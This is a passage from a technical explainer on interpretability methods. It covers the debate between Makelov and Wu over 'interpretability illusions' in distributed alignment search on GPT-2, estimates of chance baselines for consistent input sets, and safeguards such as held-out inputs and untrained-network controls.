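Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the MLP is an illusion and the one in the main vector is real. They expect similar illusions in most MLP layers between two communicating parts of a network, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP can't affect its output.

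### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label. They note that the toy network can be described in more than one way, since x − x + x copies x twice. They also argue that the check rules out good explanations. When they applied it to the third activation, the one that really carries x, only 20 percent of the effect remained, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

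That last result depends on how one scales the remaining part. Wu and colleagues leave it shorter than a unit vector. Makelov and colleagues define the check as a swap along the line that this part spans, which requires rescaling it to unit length. The output is then 5, so the third activation passes. But the supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves the same line. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works.

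On GPT-2, the two groups largely agree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues also found an IIA of about 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the main vector. They read 4 percent as a failure to find anything, so they see no successful explanation that could be an illusion. They also point out that the preference for the right name can fall without changing the answer, as when a drop in its probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the preference by about half. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift matters because several components often contribute to one answer, and three shifts of that size would change it.

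Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a second experiment, which used facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The direction only had to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, so there is little reason to expect it to work for other facts.

Later work has shifted from debating the word "illusion" to comparing the effect of swapping part of a state with the effect of swapping all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, swapping the learned direction shifts the preference by 47 percent and swapping the whole state shifts it by −8 percent, so the rest should contribute about −55 percent.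 Swapping the direction in the main vector also has a larger effect than swapping that whole vector, by 17 points, although both groups accept that this direction corresponds to something real.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to the usual DAS training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction learned this way, located just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared, and this result held across fourteen models. Inside the network, the usual objective also produced effects at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

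What counts as a real pathway is still an open question, but it now seems clear that a larger effect from a learned part is not stronger evidence for an explanation. IIA can miss the excess effect because it stops rising once the answer has changed.

### Consistent sets by chance

Choosing a region gives researchers another kind of freedom. Suppose there are n inputs, and each pair passes in both directions with probability p, independently of all other pairs. A set of k inputs contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of consistent sets of that size is

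$$E_k=\binom{n}{k}\,p^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

Geiger and colleagues used this kind of baseline for BERT. With 1,000 inputs and p = 0.5, a particular set of 15 inputs has about a 1 in 4 × 10³¹ chance of being consistent. There are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 inputs, so the expected number of consistent sets of that size is about 17. For sets of 16, the expected number is only 0.03, so the largest consistent set will probably have 15 inputs.

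At p = 0.9, the expected number is about 2.4 for sets of 69 and 0.02 for sets of 70. The largest set will therefore probably have 68 or 69 inputs. A standard approximation for very large graphs, with b = 1/p, is

$$k\approx 2\log_b n-2\log_b\log_b n+2\log_b(e/2)+1$$

It gives 15 for p = 0.5 but only 58 for p = 0.9, which is too low for a graph of this size.

These rates are for pairs, and a pair passes only if the swaps in both directions pass. If each swap passes 90 percent of the time and the two directions are independent, p is 0.81 and the largest set has about 40 inputs. Li and colleagues accept sets in which 98 percent of the pairs pass, which at p = 0.9 would raise the largest size expected by chance from 69 to about 118.

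Independent chance can't explain a set of 383 out of 1,000 inputs, such as the one for BERT's object noun phrases. Trying many locations wouldn't increase the size of the largest set much. At p = 0.5, searching 36 independent graphs instead of one would add about one input.

Real swaps, however, are far from independent, because whether a pair passes depends on properties of its two inputs, such as their answers or wording. If pairs pass only within two groups of 500 inputs, the pass rate is again about 0.5, but the largest consistent set has 500 inputs instead of 15. A flexible map can create further patterns by learning to handle only some kinds of input. The random graph is therefore a very weak baseline, and a large region can exceed it without supporting the explanation.

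### Safeguards

Testing on held-out inputs guards against a map that has memorised its training examples. Researchers have to hold out individual inputs, not just pairs, because otherwise nearly every test input has already appeared in training with a different partner. They should also hold out whole kinds of content. The maps for Pythia passed the test on new prompts with familiar names but failed on new names, so a random split would have missed the problem.

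Describing the region before testing prevents researchers from selecting the inputs that happened to pass. The description can come from the hypothesis, such as "all three numbers are below 5", or from a classifier trained on other inputs. Either way, researchers must use the description to decide whether a new input belongs to the region before they run any swaps on it. This wouldn't rule out swaps with no effect, because an inert subspace would still pass every test among English-speaking cities even if researchers had specified those cities in advance.

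Restricting the map to a rotation and to few coordinates makes it harder for the map to do the computation itself. These restrictions can't rule out dormant pathways, since the toy example needs only one direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the learned part with the whole state, which helps to detect such pathways.

As a random-network control, researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including the search for a region, on an untrained copy of the network. If all the explanation's failures in that copy involve the same few inputs, the search could exclude those inputs and still return a large region where the explanation holds perfectly. Without this control, researchers could mistake a region of similar size in the trained network for evidence of what the network learned.

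The control can make an inert subspace look like a success. An inert swap passes uninformative pairs in a trained network because the network already gives the right answer, but it fails them in an untrained network, which usually gives a wrong answer. The subspace could therefore produce a large region in the trained network and almost none in the untrained one. Scoring informative pairs separately removes this problem, but a flexible map can still produce the predicted changes.

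These safeguards would not distinguish between two algorithms that both pass, as two did for XOR. To distinguish between them, researchers have to allow themselves the same freedom in choosing neurons, a map and a region for the rival as for the original, then look for new swaps on which the two explanations predict different answers.
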